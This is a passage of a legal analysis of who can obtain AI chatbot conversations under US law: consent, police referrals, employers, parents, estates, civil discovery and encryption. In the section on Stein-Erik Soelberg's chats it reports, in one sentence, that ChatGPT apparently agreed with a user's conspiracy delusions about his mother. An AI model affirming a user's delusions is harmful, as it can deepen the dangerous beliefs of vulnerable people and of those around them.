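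In September two other ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI could cite the same clause about vendors. It would have a better argument in this case if the reviewers worked only for OpenAI, because checking answers is closer to what people expect of a service provider.

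None of these suits concerns whether a user's click authorises disclosure to the police or to a newspaper. In its 1986 report on the Stored Communications Act, a House committee thought it appropriate to infer a user's consent to disclosures consistent with a service's published rules. On that approach, consent to disclosure to vendors would extend only to vendors, and Anthropic's clause about serious harm would cover disclosure in response to a threat but not to a journalist's request. When Judge Rakoff relied on a privacy policy against Heppner, he did not have to decide whether it also counted as consent to the release of the chats.

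### When a company decides to call the police

Section 2702 of the Act lets a provider disclose content without consent or legal process when disclosure is "necessarily incident" to providing the service or to protecting the provider's own rights or property. A host whose customer was attacking its network could use this exception to give the customer's messages to a security firm or the police. The exception would not cover disclosing messages because a user had threatened a stranger.

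The Act's emergency exception lets a provider give content to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may disclose only communications relating to the emergency, and it may refuse to disclose anything. The exception does not override contracts. AWS's clause 1.4 has no emergency provision, so if AWS volunteered a customer's files to the police in an emergency, it would comply with the Act but breach the clause, unless its other terms allowed the disclosure. Anthropic reserved the right to disclose in emergencies in its consumer policy, and used it to report the Florida woman.

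In the best-known case of a company not calling the police, OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user in June 2025 for chats that described gun violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided the chats did not show a credible or imminent plan and only banned the account. In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal revealed the internal debate later that month.

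OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A user would no longer have to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack before the company could report a risk. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. After finding that the attacker had opened a second account, it promised to improve its detection of banned users who return. OpenAI said it would have reported the original account under the new rules.

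Whether the Act would have allowed that report is less clear than the public argument suggested. In June 2025 OpenAI saw no imminent danger, so it would have found it hard to claim a good-faith belief that disclosure could not wait. The Act also defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body, so on its text the emergency exception does not cover sending a conversation directly to Canadian police, though OpenAI could have given it to the FBI to pass on. OpenAI could also have argued that the user had consented through its privacy policy, or that the Act did not apply because it used the chats to train its models. The looser rule for non-content records would have let it send the account details directly to Canadian police.

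A lower threshold will also lead to more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. Novelists, frightened people and angry people all write about violence, and the company usually has only the text to judge by. A police visit based on a misread chat could itself be dangerous.

Government pressure to report could also raise a constitutional problem, because the private-search rule covers only companies that act for themselves. Courts have generally accepted the federal duty to report child abuse images because the law does not require companies to look for them. If a government required AI companies to scan chats for threats, a defendant could argue that the company had searched on the state's behalf and that the search therefore required a warrant.

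## Who consents for an employee, a child or a dead user?

Amargo Couture typed her own questions into her own account, so a court can at least ask what she agreed to. It is harder to say whose agreement counts when an employer pays for the account, or when the user is a child or has died.

### The employer's workspace

Suppose the clinic also buys a business version of a chatbot for its staff. The receptionist uses it to draft letters and to ask whether she could lose her job over an old conviction.

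The clinic may well be able to read her question. In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a compliance interface for ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. An employer's software can use the interface to copy staff conversations, uploaded files and the chatbot's memories. Anthropic lets the main owner of a business account export the organisation's conversations, and in 2025 it added a compliance interface for its Enterprise plan. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and answers in employees' mailboxes, where an employer can search them much as it searches email. Google's Vault archive covers Gemini chats in business accounts. Even if the receptionist deletes the chat, the clinic may still have a copy, because an employer can often set retention rules that keep one.

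The SCA does little to stop the clinic from passing these chats to an outsider. As with the pagers in *Quon*, the clinic's power to consent to a release by the provider depends on how a court classifies the service. But the clinic can avoid the question by exporting the chats and handing them over itself, because the Act's ban does not bind a provider's customers. The receptionist would have to rely on employment law, state privacy law or a promise in the staff handbook. Health-privacy law would still protect any patient details in her chats.

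A detective who asked the clinic for her chats could cite *United States v. Ziegler* (2007) as precedent. The FBI had heard that someone at Frontline Processing, a Montana payments company, was viewing child pornography at work. Frontline's technicians entered Jeffrey Ziegler's locked office and copied his hard drive, and the company later gave his computer to the FBI. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Ziegler reasonably expected privacy in his office and treated the technicians as agents of the government, but it upheld the search because Frontline had validly consented. The company owned the computer, its technicians had full administrative access, and it had told staff that it monitored their internet use. The judges reasoned that a work computer remains under the employer's control even when an employee keeps personal material on it.

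The same judges had first ruled that Ziegler had no expectation of privacy in the computer. Their replacement opinion assumes he had some and relies on the employer's common authority. An employee can now cite *Chatrie* to argue that her chats are private, but that would not defeat the replacement opinion. Its reasoning should extend to a chatbot workspace if the employer controls it and has told staff so. The employer's argument would be weaker if the clinic had bought a plan without export tools or promised staff that nobody would read their chats.

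A public employer is part of the government, so the Fourth Amendment binds it directly. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the city's reading of a police sergeant's pager messages because the city had a work-related reason and the search was not excessive.

### A personal account at work

If the receptionist uses her own ChatGPT account on the clinic's laptop, she is both the subscriber and the person who wrote the messages, and the clinic cannot authorise OpenAI to release anything from the account. The clinic can still let police search the laptop, where the browser may have kept traces of her chats.

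An employer may not log in to an employee's private account. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York held that the owner of a fitness business violated the Stored Communications Act by opening a former employee's private Hotmail account with login details he had left on a work computer. An employer may also be barred from using copies on its own machine for some purposes. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected emails that an employee had exchanged with her lawyer through a private Yahoo account, although her employer had recovered them from its laptop.

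Under OpenAI's consumer terms, an employer may also be able to move a personal account into its business workspace if the user signed up with a work email address. OpenAI promises to notify the user unless the employer has already done so. Once the account is moved, the employer's administrator can read its contents.

### Parents and shared accounts

In September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. A parent who links her account to her child's can set quiet hours or switch off features such as memory and image generation, but cannot read the child's conversations. If OpenAI's reviewers see signs of serious danger, the company alerts her and shares only what it thinks she needs to know. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced a weekly report for parents the same year. The report listed the characters a child had talked to and for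 how long, but did not include the conversations.

Adult ChatGPT users can choose a similar arrangement by naming a trusted contact, whom OpenAI will notify if trained reviewers find a serious safety concern about self-harm. The notice gives the general reason for concern but not chat details or transcripts.

The law gives parents more access when the child is younger. Under the federal rule on children's online privacy, a service that is directed at children under 13, or knows that a user is under 13, normally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects the child's personal information. The parent can then ask to review what the service collected, which could include the chats. No comparable federal rule covers a fifteen-year-old's private account. If a school supplies the chatbot and keeps the conversations, a parent might be able to see them under the federal law on education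 records, which lets parents inspect a child's records until the child turns 18 or goes to college.

The SCA has no provision on parental consent. A teenager is the originator of her own messages, and the Act sets no minimum age for consent. Courts have let parents consent for a child under the Wiretap Act. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a mother taped her fourteen-year-old daughter's phone calls during a custody dispute. The Sixth Circuit held that a parent may consent to such recording on a minor's behalf if she reasonably and in good faith believes it is in the child's best interests. A parent could ask for the same rule under the SCA. But the mother in *Pollock* made the tapes herself, and a court might hesitate to apply the rule where a company must judge a stranger's motives before releasing anything.

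Courts readily accept a parent's consent to a police search of a child's room. In *United States v. Rith* (1999), the Tenth Circuit upheld a search of an eighteen-year-old's bedroom on his parents' consent, partly because he paid no rent and had no lock on his door. An account with its own password looks more like the protected files in *Trulock*. If the company bars parents from reading chats, it is also harder to argue that parents share control of the account.

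A child who uses her mother's account is in a weaker position, since the mother is the subscriber and can open the whole history. Partners who share a login can probably each consent to a police search of the account, because each uses it and can read everything in it. The SCA could treat them differently, because if saved chats fall under its rule for remote storage, the partner who opened the account can consent to the release of both people's messages.

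### Ajemian v. Yahoo

John Ajemian died in a cycling accident in 2006 without a will. A court appointed his brother and sister as personal representatives of his estate, to collect his property and settle his debts. They asked Yahoo for the contents of his email account. Yahoo refused, arguing that the SCA prohibited disclosure and that its terms of service allowed it to decline.

In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held that the SCA did not bar Yahoo from disclosing a dead user's emails to his estate's personal representatives, because they could give "lawful consent" on his behalf. Yahoo had argued that consent had to come from the user himself. The court replied that nobody could then ever consent for a dead user, and estates would contain a kind of property that their representatives could not collect. It found no sign that Congress had meant to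 displace state probate law in this way.

That ruling did not give the family the emails. Since consent under the SCA does not compel disclosure, the judges sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Yahoo's terms bound the estate. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Yahoo's appeal in 2018. The ruling does not bind courts in other states.

The best argument against the ruling is that a representative may agree to something the dead person would have hated. Executors have always read the letters people left behind, but people could burn their letters, and many never think about what their accounts contain. The objection is stronger for chats because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, but weaker because the family does not also receive another person's messages.

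If other courts accept the Massachusetts reasoning, it will apply beyond email. Under that reasoning, a representative of Samuel Pina's estate could have agreed to release his Snapchat messages to his brother's lawyers. A parent could argue that she, like an estate's representative, may legally act for someone who cannot.

### Instructions for after death

Most states have since adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2015. It tells a provider whose wishes to follow, in this order:

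1. The user's choice in an online tool, if the provider offers one and lets the user change the choice at any time.
2. The user's instructions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record.
3. The provider's terms of service.

An instruction at either of the first two levels overrides a contrary clause that the user accepted only by agreeing to the terms. If the user left no instruction, the representative can normally get a catalogue of communications, listing dates and addresses, but not their contents. To get the contents, the representative needs the user's consent or a court's direction. The provider can also insist on a court finding that disclosure would not violate the SCA. Unlike the SCA, the uniform act requires the provider to disclose once the representative has met the conditions.

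Similar rules cover a user who is alive but incapacitated. Someone who holds a power of attorney can get the contents of communications only if the document expressly grants that authority. The act excludes an employer's digital assets that an employee used in the ordinary course of business, so the receptionist's family could not use it to get her work chats.

Few people have left instructions about chatbots. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets a user name up to ten people and choose which products' data they may download after a period of inactivity. It covers Gmail and Drive, but it is unclear whether it covers Gemini's memory, according to the personal website veda.ng. OpenAI's trusted contact feature alerts someone else about a living user, but does not release chats after a death.

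The uniform act borrows its definition of protected contents from the SCA. If a court followed the reasoning in Pina's case and held that a company that trains on chats falls outside the SCA, those chats might count as ordinary digital files, which a representative can usually get without the user's consent. Oddly, a family might then get everything if the user had left the training setting on, but would have to go to court if the user had switched it off.

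### Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and posted hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through the conversations. The videos show the chatbot agreeing that people were conspiring against him and that his mother's printer was a surveillance device.

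First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a San Francisco state court on 11 December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that her son's public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself, and that the estate accuses OpenAI of declining to provide the full chat history. Jay Edelson, one of the bank's lawyers, told Courthouse News that he expects the logs to show in detail how AI has turned users against people around them (*Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*).

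Adams's estate cannot consent to the release of these chats. The estate says she never used ChatGPT, so she was not the originator, the recipient or the subscriber, and an executor inherits only the rights she had. The bank could authorise the release of Adams's own emails, but for her son's chats it is in the same position as the patient's brother.

Soelberg's estate has a much better claim. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, could give lawful consent under the reasoning in *Ajemian*. Connecticut has adopted the uniform act, so she could also demand the chats if Soelberg had left instructions allowing it. Courts usually appoint an administrator when no will names an executor, so he may have left none, and she may need a judge's direction instead. She could cite his videos as evidence that he did not want secrecy, though they show consent only for the conversations he posted.

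Adams's estate might not be able to get Lyons's consent. She has to protect the interests of Soelberg's estate, and Adams's estate could have a claim against it for the killing. If the missing chats showed that Soelberg had planned the murder, she would have a reason to keep them from the bank's lawyers.

OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the court filings, but it did not address the merits of the case. According to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement to justify its refusal. The SCA would give OpenAI a stronger reason to refuse the bank, which cannot consent for Soelberg, than to refuse Lyons. In civil cases, too, OpenAI undertakes to notify users before it discloses their data, where that is legally possible and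 appropriate, but a user who has died cannot act on the notice.

OpenAI has used a dead user's chats in its defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, are also suing the company. In November 2025 it argued in court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The cases differ legally, because Raine's parents are suing over the user's own death, but it is awkward for OpenAI to argue that only the full history can settle what caused one death while it withholds the full history in another.

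Lyons filed her own suit in federal court on 29 December. Her lawyers had seen at least some of the chatbot's answers, including a mock medical report that put Soelberg's "Delusion Risk Score" near zero, according to Hagens Berman's press release, *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*.

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate the bank's case with eleven others against OpenAI, over the objections of the bank and Raine's father. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused the cases and barred discovery motions, which are usually used to ask a judge to make an opponent hand over evidence, until a coordination judge took over. Several parents in the group are suing as "successors-in-interest", which lets them pursue a dead child's legal claims. These parents may still need a court to appoint them as personal representatives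 before they can use the uniform act.

OpenAI then asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that Soelberg's killing of his mother and his suicide may have had different causes. The ruling did not address who may have access to the chats. In November 2026 Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a survey of the lawsuits against OpenAI, listed the Greenwich killings without reporting any outcome, and no court appears to have ruled publicly on access to the full history.

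## Can opponents in a lawsuit get chat logs without the users' consent?

Unlike Soelberg, most people whose chats interest a lawyer are alive and would rather keep them private. Suppose the patient's former husband sues her for custody of their children. He suspects that she has used her own ChatGPT account to talk about her brother's drinking and how badly she sleeps. In discovery, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and subpoena people and companies outside the case, so his lawyer could seek the chats from either the patient or OpenAI.

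### Asking the company

A subpoena to OpenAI for the text of a user's conversations would probably fail, because the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing content has no exception for civil discovery. In 2008 a federal court in Virginia quashed State Farm's subpoena to AOL for the emails of two sisters, insurance adjusters who had accused the insurer of fraud after Hurricane Katrina. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal judge in California refused, for the same reason, to let a clothing company obtain private messages that an artist suing it had sent through Facebook and MySpace.

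Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) reviews these decisions and concludes that the Act probably blocks civil subpoenas for chats as well. But no reported decision has squarely settled whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

The Act would still let OpenAI give the lawyer the dates and times of her sessions. If other courts adopt the reasoning in Pina's case, a company that trains on consumer chats might also have to give him the text of her chats.

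### Asking the user

The patient has much less protection than OpenAI does. Under Rule 34 of the federal rules of civil procedure, and similar state rules, a party must produce relevant documents in her "possession, custody, or control". Courts generally say that a person controls a document if she has a legal right to get it from its holder, and some also count a practical ability to get it. The patient can log in to ChatGPT and export her conversations, so she controls them even though OpenAI stores them. Colorado Lawyer therefore advises lawyers to send their request to the opposing party. Her own lawyer would review the export first and hand over only what is relevant and not privileged.

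The person who types a chat in a business account may not control it. If the clinic's receptionist left her job and then sued the clinic, she could truthfully say that she had no access to her old chats in its workspace, and the clinic would have to search for them. The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement say it has taken a similar position, that it lacks possession, custody or control of enterprise ChatGPT logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI stores many of those logs, so its argument presumably rests on contracts that leave the customer in charge of them.

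The former husband's lawyer could also subpoena the clinic for what the patient typed into its assistant. The SCA is unlikely to protect her, because the clinic is probably not a provider under that law. Under the federal health-privacy rules, a clinic may answer a lawyer's subpoena without a judge's order if the lawyer shows that he has tried to notify the patient or has sought an order restricting use of the records. She gets a chance to object, but the clinic does not need her consent.

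### Ordering someone to consent

Sometimes only the provider still has the messages, or the user refuses to retrieve them. In such cases, courts have ordered the user to consent, which lets the provider release the data without violating the Stored Communications Act (SCA).

In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the son of a murdered woman claimed that city officials had obstructed the investigation of her death. He wanted text messages that officials had sent on pagers supplied by SkyTel, which had kept copies after the city stopped using its service. The federal judge held that the Act prevented SkyTel from answering a civil subpoena but did not excuse the city from discovery. The city controlled the messages because it could authorise SkyTel to release them, so it had to do so. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a federal court in Kansas applied the same reasoning to an individual and ordered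 him to let his email provider release his stored emails.

In *Negro v. Superior Court* (2014), a company that was suing Matteo Negro, a former employee, in Florida had subpoenaed Google for his emails. A California appeals court held that a judge may not treat an uncooperative litigant as having consented, because the Act requires actual consent. But a Florida judge had meanwhile ordered Negro to consent, and he had sent Google an email doing so. The appeals court accepted that email as "lawful consent", which lifted the Act's ban on disclosure, and held that Google then had to obey the subpoena.

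Consent that a litigant signs under a judge's order may not be consent at all. Under the Fourth Amendment it would not be. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a grandmother let officers search her house after the sheriff told her he had a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that giving way to a claim of legal authority is not consent. A litigant who signs because a judge ordered it is also giving way to legal authority. The California court reasoned that Negro had a choice, since he could have refused and accepted the penalty. But the penalty can be a fine or the loss of the case, which leaves a litigant little real choice.

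Courts outside the US have not always accepted consent given under a court order. In the 1980s, American judges ordered suspects to sign forms directing foreign banks to release their records. The US Supreme Court held in *Doe v. United States* (1988) that signing such a form was not self-incriminating testimony, but a Cayman Islands court had already ruled that a signature given under threat of punishment did not count as consent under the islands' bank-secrecy law.

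I would not put much weight on the word "consent" when a judge orders a user to sign. The judge has already decided that the evidence must be disclosed, and the signature satisfies a statute that allows disclosure with a user's consent but not under a civil subpoena. The user still has some protection, since she can argue about relevance and privilege before she signs, and the judge can limit the consent to certain dates or subjects. American litigants already know this arrangement from medical records. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Judge Patti gave a woman suing over her employment two days to sign releases for two therapists and a doctor.

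### Chats about the lawsuit itself

In the same order, Judge Patti refused to let the companies Warner was suing see her conversations with AI tools. Warner was representing herself, and the companies had demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. The judge rejected the demand because it came after the deadline. He added that it would have failed anyway, because the conversations were work product.

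The companies argued that Warner had given up work-product protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Judge Patti replied that a litigant loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He described AI programs as "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, no court had previously extended this protection to a self-represented litigant's ChatGPT conversations.

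In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York case, Alpha Tech Lending and others sued the company's former president, John Recchio, over a competing venture. Recchio was representing himself, and the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers behind his court filings, along with anything he had typed that mentioned them, their company or the case. Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena on 4 June, following a Colorado federal ruling that a person preparing his own case can reasonably expect some privacy in an AI tool, even if he knows that a company collects what he types.

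Her ruling does not mention the SCA, which might have been a simpler way to defeat the subpoena. The work-product ground is better for Recchio, though, because the SCA would have stopped only OpenAI from handing over his chats, and the plaintiffs could then have demanded them from him. A work-product objection protects against both demands, as Warner's case shows. The plaintiffs told The Law Reporters that they intend to appeal.

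Justice Fischer noted that *Heppner*, which held that the defendant's chats with Claude were not work product, was a criminal case. That is a weak distinction because work-product protection also exists in criminal cases. The more important difference is that Heppner had lawyers and used Claude without their direction, while Recchio and Warner were doing their own legal work.

Some courts may also protect the chats of people who have lawyers. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas ruling, made the day before Justice Fischer's, that protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman with lawyers. But the Texas judge made the plaintiff disclose which discovery materials had gone into ChatGPT. In May a Connecticut magistrate judge ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert witness had used to select documents for her report.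 That order was on hold in July while a district judge considered an objection.

The protection also has limits. An opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. It covers only what someone wrote because of the litigation, so the patient's questions to ChatGPT about the custody hearing might qualify, but what she wrote about her sleep a year earlier would not.

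### Twenty million conversations

In all of these cases, someone wanted the chats of a known person. The news organisations suing OpenAI instead wanted the chats of strangers, hoping to show how often ChatGPT repeats their articles.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would fight any demand that compromised its users' privacy. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, under an agreement the judge approved in October, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

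Meanwhile the two sides were negotiating over how many conversations the news organisations could study. OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage, and said it could not search them without unpacking billions of files. By its account, the news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked the court for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The news organisations chose the sample from a list that gave details such as dates, and OpenAI spent more than two months removing information that could identify the users.

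In October 2025 it emerged that the two sides understood their agreement differently. OpenAI planned to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those related to the news organisations' work, but the news organisations wanted the whole sample. On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to produce all of it. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy was not adequately protected by removing identifying details and by the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with the evidence. She also pointed to a case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a full sample of five million records.

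OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that its records were whole conversations and therefore far more revealing than the Anthropic records, which were single prompts with their answers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). In a separate objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited the news organisations' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant to their requests. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

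Judge Wang refused to reconsider, and on 5 January 2026 Judge Stein affirmed her orders. According to Lee, he relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample (20 million logs, down from tens of billions), the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. The ABA Journal quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That is the test for reviewing a magistrate judge's discovery orders, so his decision does not show that he would have made the same order.

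OpenAI had handed over the sample in December, but it had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, around a thousand per conversation. According to the News Plaintiffs, Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They appear to be two sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had compiled for its own research. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had already removed identifying details from the larger set by June 2023. If so, users' conversations were available to an opponent partly because OpenAI had prepared them for its own use.

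In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. They accuse it of falsely claiming it could not search its logs, and of continuing to delete conversations after the May 2025 order. They say more than a million conversations they had selected for the sample disappeared and that OpenAI substituted others. They want the court to find that the logs contain substantial copying of their articles, and to tell the jury so. These are one side's allegations, although Judge Wang said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order.

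A person who deletes a conversation, or uses ChatGPT's Temporary Chat setting, expects OpenAI to erase it, but the news organisations complain partly that OpenAI erased such conversations.

### Why the users could not refuse

The users had no say because none of them was a party to the case. Discovery rules let parties and subpoena recipients object, but this demand went to OpenAI for data that OpenAI held. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user named Aidan Hunt asked to join the case to challenge the preservation order, which he described as mass surveillance. Judge Wang refused and rejected that description. After OpenAI later removed the details linking conversations to accounts, nobody reading the sample could have told a user that her chat was in it.

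That left OpenAI to speak for its users, and it had its own reasons to withhold the logs, since they might help the news organisations win. When Judge Wang refused to reconsider her order, she asked why OpenAI had spent so much time and money removing identifying details from all 20 million conversations if it had never intended to produce them. Some of OpenAI's arguments were good despite its motives. Removing names does not always make people anonymous. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 unnamed users, and New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

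Courts recognise this kind of privacy interest, but in discovery they weigh it against the value of the evidence. OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the Second Circuit set aside an order to hand over thousands of wiretapped calls, partly because the order was not limited to relevant ones. Judge Stein distinguished the case because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. His reasoning explains why their privacy interest is weaker than that of people whom the government secretly recorded, but not why the news organisations should see irrelevant conversations.

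The other conversations were probably relevant. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission, and it depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers replace the originals in the market. According to Lee, Judge Wang found that conversations containing no copied text could be evidence on that point. The news organisations also need those conversations to calculate how common copying is.

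Another judge of the same court had been more protective in *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), which concerned chat logs from a weight-loss app. She ordered the company to use search terms to find the relevant chats, and held that the plaintiffs were not entitled to the rest. A judge could reasonably have done the same with ChatGPT's logs. The judge had discretion over how much weight to give the users' privacy, and their lack of consent did not settle the matter.

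A judge does not have to weigh users' privacy against an opponent's need for their records if Congress has already prohibited the disclosure. In 2008, when Viacom was suing YouTube for copyright infringement, a judge of the same court refused to make YouTube hand over videos that users had marked as private. He held that the SCA protected the users even though YouTube was the defendant, and that they had not consented to the disclosure by accepting YouTube's terms.

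OpenAI's objection to Judge Stein did not mention the SCA. The Act protects the contents of a communication whether or not anyone's name is attached, so removing identifying details might not have satisfied it. But OpenAI would have had to show that the Act applied to the company, which would have been difficult under the reasoning in Pina's case.

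## Which data can a provider read, and what can it hand over when it cannot?

OpenAI could remove identifying details from 20 million conversations before giving them to the news organisations because it could read them. Some providers store only encrypted files that they cannot read, so they can comply fully with a warrant and still give the police nothing usable.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, usually a long random number, can restore it. Control of the key can change as the data moves, so a host that cannot read the patient's message to her clinic may be able to read it a second later.

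### Stored, in transit and in use

When the patient presses enter, her browser encrypts the message and sends it to the software firm's server. Someone spying on the café wifi would see only scrambled text. The machine that answers the connection decrypts the message and passes it on. This machine is often a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among many servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the design of Apple's cloud service for AI requests, gives the example of a load balancer that records thousands of users' requests while engineers are tracing a fault. The firm's server then sends the message to the host over another encrypted connection, and the host's machine decrypts it again.

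The host also encrypts what it writes to disk. This prevents someone who steals the disk from reading the data, but anyone who can use the key can still read it.

Data is hardest to protect while in use, because a processor normally works on readable data in its memory and the host's administrators control the machine. Administrators often have emergency access for outages, and Apple warns that one who is backing up a failing server could copy users' data by accident. A company can truthfully promise encryption "in transit and at rest" while its staff can still read the data as it is being processed.

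### Who controls the key

Large cloud companies use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file and a root key encrypts the data key, so the host can safely store the encrypted data key beside the file. Anyone who can use the root key can decrypt every file whose data key it encrypts. The root key normally stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it.

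By default the host holds the root key. If a detective serves a warrant for the patient's stored conversation, the host can decrypt it and hand over readable text without involving the software firm. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, argues that the host might have to hand over the key or use it to decrypt the data for the police.

A customer can also manage its own keys inside the host's system. The customer decides which people and programs may use the root key, and can disable it, but the key stays in the host's hardware. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a reply to questions about a 2018 statute on data stored abroad, calls such keys "inaccessible to AWS". The Uptime Institute treats them as still accessible to the host. The disagreement is partly about what access means. AWS's hardware can prevent an engineer from copying the key, but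 AWS's systems use it every time the customer opens a file. If AWS could make its systems use the key without the customer's permission, a warrant could yield readable text.

The customer can instead keep the root key outside the host, on equipment it runs itself, as AWS's *External key stores* describes. Whenever AWS needs to open a data key, it sends a request through the customer's proxy, a go-between program. AWS also adds a layer of encryption with its own key, so neither side can open the file alone. If the customer disconnects the proxy, AWS can't decrypt anything new, though some services keep a data key in memory for a few minutes.

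A warrant served on the host would then yield an encrypted file, plus any readable copy the host had kept. The detective would also have to approach the software firm. The proxy can log and refuse each request, so a host under a secrecy order might be unable to open an old file without alerting its customer.

A host can still read data while processing it, even if the customer keeps the encryption keys outside the host's systems. *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM* (2026), an engineer's guide to building a proxy for such external keys, points out that AWS could copy readable text before encrypting it, or keep the data keys, and that a court could then compel AWS to produce them. The guide advises anyone who distrusts the cloud company to encrypt data before uploading it. AWS expects few customers to use external keys, because a customer loses access to its files whenever its own equipment fails.

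Under the strictest arrangement, the user's device encrypts the data with a key that never leaves the device, so the provider stores data it cannot read. Investigators must then go to the user, seize the device or find another copy, perhaps on the phone of the other person in the conversation.

| Arrangement | What a warrant served on the host yields | Who else the police need |
|---|---|---|
| The host holds the keys | Readable text | Nobody |
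| The customer manages keys inside the host's system | Readable text if the host can make its system use the key, otherwise a scrambled file | Possibly the customer |
| The customer holds keys outside the host | A scrambled file and any readable copies the host kept | The customer |
| The user's device encrypts the data | A scrambled file | The user, or someone else with a copy |

In all four arrangements the host can hand over the records it creates itself, such as the account name, times of access and network addresses, so encrypting a conversation does not hide that it took place.

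Who holds the encryption key affects what a provider can hand over more than where the data is stored. The US Department of Justice says a company under American jurisdiction can be required to produce data in its custody and control, wherever it stores it. But AWS says it can answer legal requests only where it has the technical ability to do so. It also says that between 2020, when it began reporting the figure, and June 2025, it gave the US government no content stored outside the United States by business or government customers. AWS credits legal protections as well as encryption, so it is unclear from this figure how much encryption contributed.

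According to JD Supra, the Justice Department calls the 2018 CLOUD Act "encryption neutral" because it creates no new power to make providers decrypt communications but does not stop them from decrypting voluntarily. The Uptime Institute's argument does not depend on a new power, because a host that holds both the file and the key already controls the readable text. If it decrypts the file to satisfy a valid warrant, it is only producing what it has.

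### Microsoft's recovery keys

A company can also hold the key to data that was never on its machines. *Microsoft gave FBI keys to unlock encrypted data, exposing major privacy flaw* (Thomas Brewster, Forbes, January 2026) describes a search warrant that the FBI served on Microsoft in early 2025. Investigators in Guam believed that three laptops held evidence of a plot to steal Covid unemployment money, but BitLocker, the program that encrypts the disk on many Windows computers, had locked all three.

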